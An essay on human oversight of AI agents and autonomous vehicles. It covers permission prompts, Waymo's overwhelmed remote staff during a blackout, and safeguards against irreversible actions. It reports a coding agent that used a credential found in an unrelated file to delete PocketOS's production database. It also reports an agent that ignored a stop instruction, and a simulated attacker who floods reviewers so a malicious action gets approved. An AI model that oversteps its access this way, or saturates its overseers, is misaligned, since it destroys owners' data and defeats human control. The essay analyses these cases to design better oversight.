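Handing the decision to a person makes sense, but doing so through ordinary permission prompts is much harder to defend, because Anthropic's own study found that people approve most of the dangerous commands these prompts show them. A user who returns to a stalled job has not followed the work and wants it to continue, so approving the next command is tempting. The user may pay more attention than the testers did, because the interruption is unusual, but the study did not test this. A safer design would pause the agent, list the blocked actions and why they were blocked, and ask the user what they want done. The user's answer would also give the check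 a clearer instruction for evaluating later actions. If nobody is present, stopping is sensible for most coding work, because it can wait until someone returns.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users seem to move away from approving each step. Blockchain News reports figures from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which appeared before auto mode became the default. New users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between two user messages.

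Experienced users may interrupt more because they supervise differently, watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. But some of the rise would occur even if they were no more watchful, because users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt to stop one they could otherwise have refused. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, arguing that these users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. The figures also do not show how many interruptions prevented harm. Many may only have corrected the agent's approach or added something the user had forgotten to mention.

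Interrupting the agent works well when mistakes build up slowly and someone can undo them, as in a long rewrite of a program whose earlier versions are saved. It gives little protection against a single command that deletes a database in a second. It also requires someone to watch, but one attraction of auto mode is that users can leave the agent alone for hours.

A stop button should cut off the agent's access to its tools, so that stopping does not depend on the agent following instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

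## Waymo's remote staff in the San Francisco blackout

Claude Code stops when it needs an answer and nobody is there, which is harmless for most coding work. Waymo's driverless taxis also stop when they need an answer from a person, but they may stop in the middle of a street. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars sent requests for help at once that Waymo's staff fell behind. Stopped cars then blocked other traffic, including an ambulance.

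### From noon to midnight

Fortune reports that a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it should cross. The assistants advise the cars but do not drive them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

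The timeline combines two filings to the state's utilities regulator, one by Waymo (2026) and one by the city's transport agency (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals; its cars cope well for several hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
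| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 pm | Emergency staff phone Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives most of its reports about driverless cars |

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes ordinary delays, such as waiting in traffic, so fewer stops resulted from unanswered requests. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

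Even a small share of failures did harm. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and one public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA found 42 separate reports about driverless cars, compared with 6 the previous Saturday, and believes staff were too busy to record many others.

Waymo's emergency phone line failed at the same time. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. At a city hearing in March, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge of requests, which meant the problem itself made it harder for the city to report it. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

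### Requests that arrive together

On a normal day, one car's need for help has little to do with another's. Suppose Waymo's staff can answer 40 requests a minute and usually receive 20, so they seem to have twice the capacity they need. If the requests are independent, the staff will receive more than 40 in a minute only about once a month, and they will clear the excess almost immediately.

If a blackout tripled the cars' requests to 60 a minute, the backlog would grow by 20 a minute.

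| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 60 | 1,200 | 30 minutes |

If a requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer s, a request that arrives after t minutes waits

t(a − s) / s.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 30 a minute after half an hour, the staff shorten the queue by only 10 a minute and need another hour to clear it. This may help explain why most of the city's reports came after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars without passengers still had to reach a depot or a parking space, and many would have met more dark traffic signals on the way.

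A real queue would not grow quite so steadily. A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the growth, but it may block other cars that then need help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the stationary cars were blocking each other. Staff might have to free one particular car before several others can move, and they cannot do this well if their system treats every car separately. Smith also speculated that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests.

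Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. Acting early would keep the backlog smaller, since the staff in the example would have 100 requests to clear after five minutes and 600 after thirty.

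Software agents can produce the same kind of surge. If a hundred agents use one database and it fails, all of them may request permission within a minute to switch to a backup. A company that hired only enough reviewers for the average daily number of requests would have far too few during the surge. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that can affect groups of agents.

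### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Waymo told the regulator that its cars wait for an answer to avoid crossing an intersection when they shouldn't. This precaution is sensible if the answer comes in a few seconds, but each extra minute adds to the harm of waiting. In the expected-loss rule, this harm is part of C, the damage from refusing a sound action.

For example, suppose a safe crossing does 1 unit of good and a crash does 10,000 units of harm. If waiting does no harm, the car should cross only when the chance of a crash is below about 0.01%. If waiting would hold up an ambulance and do 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 1%. The car may therefore be right to wait at 5 pm but not at 5:30, if an ambulance has come up behind it by then, even though the intersection looks the same.

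A car's third choice is to pull over. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a reasonably safe place or state to stop in. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard. If a car pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it should arguably count as still needing a human backup.

Several companies already have a rule for when a car cannot reach a remote assistant in time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that cars are often designed to pull over in that case. Some Waymo cars nevertheless stood in the middle of intersections during the blackout. Either their rule did not cover a long queue for assistants, or the cars could not pull over where they were.

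It is also unclear how much of the delay came from the queue. Experts told Axios they suspected a loss of mobile phone service, and LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* quotes a Waymo spokesperson who partly blamed "local connectivity". In a later filing, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the number of requests. The cause matters because a car that has lost its connection has to rely on a rule stored in the car, however many staff are available.

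### A simulated reviewer who tires

The queue example assumes that staff work just as well after hundreds of requests as they did at the start. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose judgement gets worse. The reviewer is always right up to a capacity of C reviews (a different quantity from the C in the expected-loss rule). After that, reliability falls by 0.02 with each further review until it reaches 0.2. For review number n, it is

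r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th review, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan combined this reviewer with a guard, software that gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions that score above a chosen threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest run automatically. The test set contained 125 actions by coding agents. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest harmful actions through.

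| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Harmful actions let through at that rate | Harmful actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating 80 of the 125 actions worked best. The guard then let some harmful actions run without review, but the reviewer made fewer mistakes on the actions it did review. Only about 15 reviews were done at the lowest reliability, compared with about 60 when the guard escalated everything.

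The percentages do not predict how a real team would perform, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. Turan acknowledges that the advantage of escalating less follows directly from that assumption. Fatigue on the curve also depends only on the number of reviews, so a break does not help the reviewer recover. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start.

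The actions were also unusual, because Turan chose mostly hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 as harmful, including 52 that needed a person's approval but not necessarily a refusal. The guard was weak, and it could catch all 83 only by escalating nearly all the harmless actions too. A better guard would let through fewer harmful actions and might change the best escalation rate.

The model is more useful for deciding whether an extra request is worth the reviewer's attention. Suppose one more request arrives early in a long queue. It pushes all the later requests back one place, so 40 of them lose 0.02 of reliability each, or 0.8 in total. If all harmful actions are equally bad, escalating the extra request is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% as likely to be harmful as the average of those 40. This result does not depend on how common harmful actions are, though the 80% comes from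 Turan's assumed curve. Hundreds of routine confirmations would fail this test if they delayed the review of riskier requests.

An attacker could create such a surge deliberately. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard escalates 88% of the harmless actions, sending 50 of them gives the malicious action a 40% chance of approval. When the guard escalates only 26%, the attacker must send about 100 before the chance rises above zero. The lower rate delays the attack but does not prevent it, because an attacker who sends about 250 harmless actions is equally likely to succeed against either guard.

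### Comparing the remedies

Waymo and the state of California have each tried some of the possible remedies. The table shows six of them applied to the queue that receives 60 requests a minute when staff can answer only 40.

| Remedy | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each reviewer's load | Staff do not have to rush or work while exhausted | Something else must deal with the other 20 requests a minute |
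| Put urgent requests first | The most harmful delays become short | Everyone else waits longer |
| Answer a whole class at once | One decision can clear hundreds of requests | One mistake affects all of them |
| Agree on rules in advance | Many requests never reach the staff | The rules cover only causes that somebody foresaw |
| Keep spare staff | Half as many staff again could keep up | They have little to do on most days |
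| State what happens if nobody answers | No request waits forever | The chosen action may be wrong in a particular case |

Limiting reviewers' workload protects the quality of the answers they give, but the remaining requests still need to be prioritized, covered by a general answer or handled by a default.

Answering urgent requests first adds little delay for other cars if few requests are urgent. If 6 of the 60 requests each minute come from cars blocking an emergency route, staff can answer those immediately and still handle 34 others. After half an hour, a new request from any other car waits about 18 minutes, compared with 15 if no requests had priority. Waymo told the city hearing that it had created a triage-type system to set priorities. As with overtriage at a disaster, the benefit disappears if staff label too many requests urgent.

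Answering a whole class of requests at once shortens the queue much more. Suppose 50 of the 60 requests each minute are about dark signals. One decision to let cars treat those signals as four-way stops would remove 500 of the 600 waiting requests and leave only 10 new ones a minute. The staff could clear the other 100 in less than four minutes. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives its cars more information and reduces requests.

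A general answer also spreads any mistake in it to every car that uses it. Senator Markey's report describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The same mistake in a fleet-wide instruction could endanger children at many bus stops. Such instructions should therefore include conditions each car can check. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic at some intersections, so a car would have needed to look for an officer before treating a dark signal as a four-way stop.

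Companies can prepare such instructions in advance for common emergencies. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. But blackout plans do not cover every cause of a surge. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and traffic came to a standstill again. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor attributed much of the disruption to Waymo cars. He also cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency workers had not worked as designed.

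Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that managers can respond sooner. An alert for any sudden increase in requests would be safer, because nobody would have to predict the cause. Managers could then look at what the requests have in common and decide whether one answer would fit them all.

Spare staff can help with causes nobody foresaw, but they are expensive. In the example, a team large enough to answer 60 requests a minute would need only a third of its capacity on a normal day. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Cities can share staff if their emergencies come at different times, but a single local emergency could still overwhelm a shared team. The 829 cars in the blackout area equalled more than a quarter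 of that worldwide fleet.

State senators considered requiring at least one remote assistant or driver for every three driverless taxis, according to a California Legislature analysis of the version of SB 1246 then under discussion. For 3,000 cars, that would mean 1,000 people, about 14 times as many as Waymo had on duty. Outsiders can't easily judge how many would be enough, because every company refused to tell Senator Markey how often its cars need help.

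California has also set deadlines for autonomous vehicle companies. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that, from 1 July 2026, companies must answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. Companies must also report when several of their cars are immobilised at once. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of an area that emergency officials have closed.

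To meet the 30-second deadline during a surge, a company would probably need staff who answer only the emergency line and can move the car without joining the queue for remote assistance. The governor signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that it allows fines of up to $10,000 when driverless cars obstruct emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. These fines give companies a reason to prepare, but they don't help an ambulance that is already waiting.

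### What to do when nobody answers

Every other remedy can fail, so the car also needs a time-out rule for how long to wait and what to do next. Suppose blocking an intersection does 1 unit of harm a minute, while leaving to park does 5 units because it strands the passenger. If the company has no idea when an answer will come, the car could wait five minutes and then leave. The total harm would be at most 10 units, and never more than twice that of the best choice in hindsight.

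But a company usually knows something about the wait. If 600 requests are ahead of the car and staff answer 40 a minute, the car will wait 15 minutes for an answer. It should leave immediately, since waiting even five minutes would only add to the harm. So a system that shows the expected wait as soon as a request joins the queue is better than one that starts the same countdown for every request.

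The time-out rule also has to specify a safe place to stop. A software agent that pauses halfway through changing a database may hold a lock that prevents other programs from using the data, much as a car stopped in an intersection blocks traffic. The agent should ask for approval before taking the lock. If it has to ask later and no answer arrives in time, it should undo the unfinished change and release the lock.

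Letting an action go ahead without a reviewer's answer is reasonable only if a mistake would do little harm or waiting would clearly be worse. Otherwise, an attacker could flood the reviewers with requests, and a harmful action would run as soon as its time expired, even if the reviewers had not yet tired.

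## The PocketOS database deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted the company's live database with a single command. Unlike Waymo's cars, which waited too long for people to answer, the agent ran the command without waiting for anyone's answer.

### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The fullest description comes from PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's software, when it found that a credential did not match. It looked for another credential and found a token, a kind of digital key, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and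 remove web domains, but it also gave full access to PocketOS's account at Railway, which hosted the company's data.

The agent then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give commands, to delete a volume, or block of cloud storage, that held the production database. Railway's system accepted the token and carried out the request. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

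Within ten minutes Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its data. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### The date and the recovered data

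The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane published his account on Saturday 25 April, writing that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon" and calling 23 April the day before the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database also give 24 April. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), gives the Saturday. The OECD's monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), appears under 27 April.

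The OECD entry, which an AI wrote, also reports "significant data loss". That matches Crane's first account, but he wrote it before Railway recovered the data. He announced the recovery about two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the customer was running again with all its data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The evidence for full recovery comes from the two companies, but they agree on it despite having been in open dispute. PocketOS probably lost little or no data permanently, though its customers went a weekend without three months of records.

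Cooper told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Most of the two days therefore passed before Crane reached someone who could start it. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

### Three explanations

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway accepted some of the criticism but described the token and the backups differently.

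| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token can do everything | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup screen did not make the choice clear |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and offsite disaster copies survived |
| Delay | Nothing stood between the request and the loss | The dashboard held deletions for 48 hours, but the older API route did not |

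Both were partly right about the token. Railway's *Public API* explains that customers can limit a token to one workspace or one environment, such as staging. But they cannot limit the tokens they create in the dashboard to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. If the domains belonged to the production environment, even the narrowest token might have allowed the deletion.

Crane also had good reason to think the backups were gone. He quoted Railway's documentation, which states that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Railway kept the disaster copies for events such as fires and hardware failures, and customers could not restore them without its staff.

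The third explanation came from the agent. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. Several headlines called this a confession, but a language model produces such an answer from its training and the conversation so far, and Live Science notes that agents can also write what will appease the user. We would therefore expect an apology that accepts every accusation whether or not it describes the real cause.

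The statement is still useful as a list of things to check. Crane confirmed that the rule against destructive commands resembled Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. A log of the agent's commands could show whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting it, but no log can confirm that it "guessed". An engineer who took that word at face value might add a sterner instruction, even though the existing instructions did not stop the agent.

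### When a person could have stepped in

There were several chances to prevent the deletion before the agent sent its request. Whoever created the token could have given it narrower permissions or kept it out of the agent's reach. When the agent's first credential failed, it could have stopped and asked for the right one. Instead, it searched an unrelated file for another credential, which was a clear warning sign, and software could have paused it at that point.

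An approval prompt for the command itself would have been a weaker safeguard. The command contained the word "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and digits identifying the volume. A careful reviewer might have refused any deletion during a staging task, but nothing in the command showed that the volume held production data, and studying it for longer would not have revealed this. There was no hurry, because the staging task could have waited until Monday.

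Once Railway had accepted the request, nobody could interrupt it, so even an instant reaction to the command would have saved nothing. Larger jobs sometimes leave a little more time. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a person who needed ten seconds to react would have lost about 4,800 files and saved the rest.

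Crane wanted services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner. A person would then have had to approve the command. This would have worked only if the message had named the production database, because an owner who expects staging work may approve a vague request.

### Four measures that would have helped

**Narrow credentials** block an action regardless of why the agent attempts it. If the agent's token had worked only in staging, Railway would have refused the request. Railway promised to make the choice of token clearer, and its newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens and lets the customer choose which projects an agent can reach. An agent can still misuse any destructive tool it legitimately has, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the connection's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".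 In December 2026, customers still could not restrict a dashboard token to particular operations. A company that needs such a limit can put its own small program between the agent and Railway to hold the token and forward only requests about domains.

**Delayed deletion** would have made the incident minor, because Crane noticed it within minutes. Railway (2025) had introduced a 48-hour wait for deleted projects after customers repeatedly asked it to restore ones they had deleted by accident. It later added the same wait for volumes, but only for deletions made in the dashboard, and agents mostly use the API. A week after the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volume deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. The company delayed the deletion of backups too.

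The new rule did not cover wiped volumes. In May, a customer asked for help after replacing a database volume (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). According to the reply, a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, but a wiped one has "no path forward". A provider that adds a safeguard to one destructive command has to look for others with the same result.

People also need to see that an action is on hold. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, found deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful command. When Railway schedules a deletion, it emails the customer a restoration link, which also helps them notice a deletion they didn't want.

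**Backups stored separately** saved PocketOS. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* tells customers that only copies they export themselves survive the deletion of a project or volume. It recommends practising a restore and recording how long it took and how old the copy was. Crane would have learned from such a drill that his newest usable copy was three months old. The agent's credentials must not give access to the separate copy, or one mistake can still destroy both the copy and the live data.

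**A preview of effects** might have shown what the command left out, with a message such as "This deletes the production database and all its backups". The sealed workspace copy that Wu and colleagues used to test commands could not show this, because the damage happened on the servers of Railway, the hosting company, so Railway has to provide the preview. Its dashboard already lets customers review a list of changes before any take effect, and its own agent has to submit destructive changes for the same review.

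The danger was already known. Futurism recalls that in summer 2025 the owner of another software startup complained that Replit's coding agent had wiped a key company database. In both cases, an agent working on software could reach live data and destroy it. The remedy was also known, since Railway had its 48-hour hold by then, but Railway had not applied it to the route the PocketOS agent took.

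### How to make an action reversible

Engineers have four main ways to make an action reversible, and each has a different weakness.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Save the state before the action and restore it if necessary | Restoring can erase later work |
| Staged change | Prepare the change, check it, then apply it | Later steps may need a result that does not exist yet |
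| Holding period | Put the item out of use now and destroy it later | Someone has to notice in time |
| Compensating action | Take a second action that offsets the first | Other people may already have reacted |

A snapshot can store only the old versions of blocks of data that have since changed, instead of copying the whole database. Restoring a daily snapshot can still lose almost a day's work, so Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which keeps periodic full copies and a log of every change since. To return to 2:59 pm, the system loads the last full copy made before then and replays the log up to that minute. It does this in a second database, so staff can copy the missing rows back to the original without erasing what other people have added since.

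Restoring an agent's environment may also mean that it no longer matches the agent's record of its work. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context and environment together, but keeps information from the failed attempt so the agent can avoid repeating it. Older tools, such as DMTCP from 2009, can save and restore running programs but do not manage an agent's recovery during a long task.

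Staging works best when software checks a whole task at once. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent make reversible local changes but holds back effects on the outside world, such as messages, until the task ends. The system then checks all the effects together and either releases or discards them. This can reveal steps that look harmless individually but are harmful in combination. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that instead runs tools immediately but makes their effects permanent only when it settles them as a group. This suits a step whose result the agent needs before it can continue, provided the tool can still undo the effect.

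Compensating actions come from database research. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) traces them to the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987 as a way to handle transactions too long to run as a single unit. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies the idea to groups of agents. Each operation T₁, T₂, … has a compensating operation C₁, C₂, …. If operation Tⱼ fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁.

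Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel, but cannot get a rental car. The system cancels the hotel and then the flight. Cancelling in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. The traveller may still lose money to a cancellation fee.

### How well agents repair their own mistakes

The PocketOS agent did its damage while trying to fix something. Abdelwahab says agents tend to keep going after a mistake, whereas a person stops and asks for help. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) supports this worry with measurements from recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. For example, the code might put a product in a shopping cart and save an address, then fail while placing the order. When the agent rewrites the code and runs it again, it may add the product a second time.

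They estimate that 24.6% of these recoveries did harm, with a plausible range of 16% to 34%. Among the 143 cases they could judge, they found 30 harmful recoveries, and the damage was still there when the agent finished in all of them. Two-thirds were duplicates. In the rest, the agent deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the cases came from one simulated shopping application, and most of the models were old or small, so today's best agents may do better. The rate was 29.5% for models from before 2025 and 14.6% for later ones, but one small model supplied most of the later cases.

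A standard defence against duplicates gives each operation an identifier, and the service ignores a second request with the same one. In a pilot with 17 cases, this did not measurably reduce harm, because the model gave the repeated operation a new identifier. Trofimov and Novikov also worked out that software treating identical requests as repeats would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases it would also have matched requests that the task required, such as putting a product back after emptying the cart.

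*UndoBench* (2026) also found severe duplication when a service carried out a request but its confirmation was lost. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one condition, the agents restored an earlier state less than 1% of the time on average, and their written reasoning suggested they rarely tried. Explicit recovery strategies helped general-purpose agents, but even the most capable did not recover completely.

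A saved copy is more reliable than an undo that an AI writes afterwards. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) compared the two for changes to an agent's own instructions. The saved copy brought back the old behaviour. The AI-written undo scored about 0.16 lower on a scale where 1 means full restoration, and about one task in six ended differently. The average success rate hardly moved, because 20 results went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. A company that checked only the average would have thought the undo had worked.

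Such measurements are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that 27 dealt with rollback and none measured how well recovery worked. Until a company has measured this itself, it should have the agent stop after a failed destructive step and leave the repair to a tested procedure that someone else starts.

### Harm that an undo cannot reach

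In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway itself. In the company's incident report, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write that the attacker obtained secrets from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces. Railway cancelled every user session and token about 37 hours after the first break-in. But some of the secrets were keys to other companies' AI services, and TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the stolen keys led to about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use. Replacing a stolen key stops further use of it, but the thief still has any information already obtained with it.

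A sent message can also be impossible to undo. A system can hold an email for ten minutes so that the sender can cancel it, but a recipient who has read it may already have acted on it. If an agent controlling a vehicle or machine injures someone, restoring the software to an earlier state does not heal the injury. For these actions, safeguards have to work before the action affects anything outside the system.

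Even a deletion is reversible only for as long as the hold lasts. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 5 pm on a Friday, a 48-hour hold ends at 5 pm on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. Suppose that people are equally likely to notice an error in any hour and take m hours on average. A hold of H hours then saves a share

1 − e^(−H/m)

of the wrongly deleted items. With an average of 24 hours, a 48-hour hold saves about 86% and a seven-day hold about 99.9%. To reach the 94% that made immediate approval worthwhile in the first worked example, a company with a 48-hour hold would have to notice errors within about 17 hours on average. Longer holds use more storage, and they are a poor fit for data that the company has a duty to erase promptly.

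Undoing a mistake can also remove other ways to recover. When a customer restores one of Railway's volume backups, the system deletes every newer backup, so someone who panics and picks too old a copy may lose better ones. Point-in-time recovery is safer because it creates a second database and leaves the original in place while staff check the result.

Small changes that staff could easily have undone at the time can become irreversible as they accumulate. Suppose an agent tidies 500 customer records a day and gets some of them wrong. Railway's point-in-time recovery goes back about four weeks. If nobody notices for eight weeks, the agent will have changed 28,000 records, and half of those changes will be too old to undo with point-in-time recovery. An older monthly snapshot may hold the original versions, but staff would have to separate the agent's changes from two months of their own.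 The company could avoid this by logging the old value of every record the agent changes, and by pausing the agent after every 2,000 changes until someone has checked a sample.

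## A decision procedure drawn from the cases

Stopping to wait would have saved PocketOS's database, but a driverless car that stopped to wait in San Francisco got in an ambulance's way. A procedure that works in both cases has to depend on the facts that made waiting right in one and wrong in the other. The table compares the cases, including the Patriot and airliner accidents, which have a row each.

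| Case | Time to decide | If nobody acts | Can people undo it? | Feedback to the person deciding | When the real checking happens | Do requests arrive together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire command | Usually under a minute | The fire spreads | Seldom | Within minutes | On the scene, as events match expectations or don't | Sometimes |
| Developers reviewing agents | Minutes to hours | Finished code waits | Usually, before release | Quick for crashes, slow for security holes | Afterwards, through tests and reading | Seldom |
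| Experiments on AI advice | Seconds to minutes | People have to answer | No real harm to undo | Set by the researchers | Beforehand, by the researchers | No |
| Triage | About a minute per patient | The patient waits | The category, but not a death | Little at the scene | Beforehand, in the choice of signs, and later in hospital | Yes |
| Patriot batteries | About a minute | In automatic mode, it fires | Only by aborting the missile in flight | After the launch | Beforehand, in the criteria for a hostile track | Not in these accidents |
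| Airliners | Under a minute | Both fly on | Only before they meet | Almost none | Beforehand, in the design of the warnings | Two linked decisions |
| Claude Code | As long as the user likes | The command waits, or runs in auto mode | Depends on the command | Little about harmful approvals | Just before the command, by software | Often, one after another |
| Waymo in the blackout | Seconds to minutes | The car waits | Not the delay it causes | Slowed by the same surge | While the car waits, by remote staff | Yes |
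| PocketOS | Days | The command runs | Only with the host's help | Within minutes | After the deletion | No |

Overseers can't tell how urgent an action is from how fast it happens. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, but the agent's task could have waited until Monday. A car at a dark traffic light also needs only a few seconds to cross, but every minute it waits may do more harm.

Much of the useful checking took place before anyone was in a hurry. The designers of triage systems had already chosen which signs to check, and those of the airliners' warning system had worked out which way each aircraft should go. But early decisions can also be wrong, and the Patriot crew had one minute to judge a symbol based on criteria that somebody had made too broad years before.

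Unlike fire commanders, who soon see whether they were right, people who approve an agent's commands may never find out. A procedure for overseers should therefore rely on questions whose answers someone can check, such as whether a tested backup exists, and as little as possible on whether a command looks right. It also has to keep most requests from needing human review, or staff will fall behind when many arrive at once.

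### Fast-and-frugal trees

A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of questions in a fixed order, in which at least one answer to each question settles the decision. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the triage system START as an example. *FFTrees* (Phillips, Neth and colleagues, 2017) contrasts such trees with statistical methods that weigh most or all of the available evidence. Once an answer settles the decision, nothing the person learns later can change it. This saves time, but it also means that a wrong answer near the start does the most damage.

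Doctors at a rural hospital in Michigan sent about 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, although only a quarter of the patients in the unit had had a heart attack. Researchers introduced a chart of about 50 probabilities to help the doctors decide whom to send there. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, gave residents the chart on cards and took the cards away on alternate weeks. The cards made no difference to how many patients went to the unit.

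However, admissions had already fallen at least six months before the trial, after a talk that explained the chart. The odds that a patient went to the unit dropped by 83%, which would lower an admission rate of 90% to about 60%. The residents now judged patients as accurately as the chart could at its best, whether or not they looked at it. Green and Mehr suggest that the talk had drawn attention to the signs that mattered, and they developed a decision tree with only a few yes-or-no questions.

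The trial tested the chart, not the tree. It also had no comparison hospital, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017) report in *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* that a tree of this kind put all 15 patients with heart attacks in the high-risk group, along with 35 of the 74 without. The total of 89 patients matches the number in Green and Mehr's trial year. If the researchers built the tree from the same patients, it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

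### Trees against statistical models

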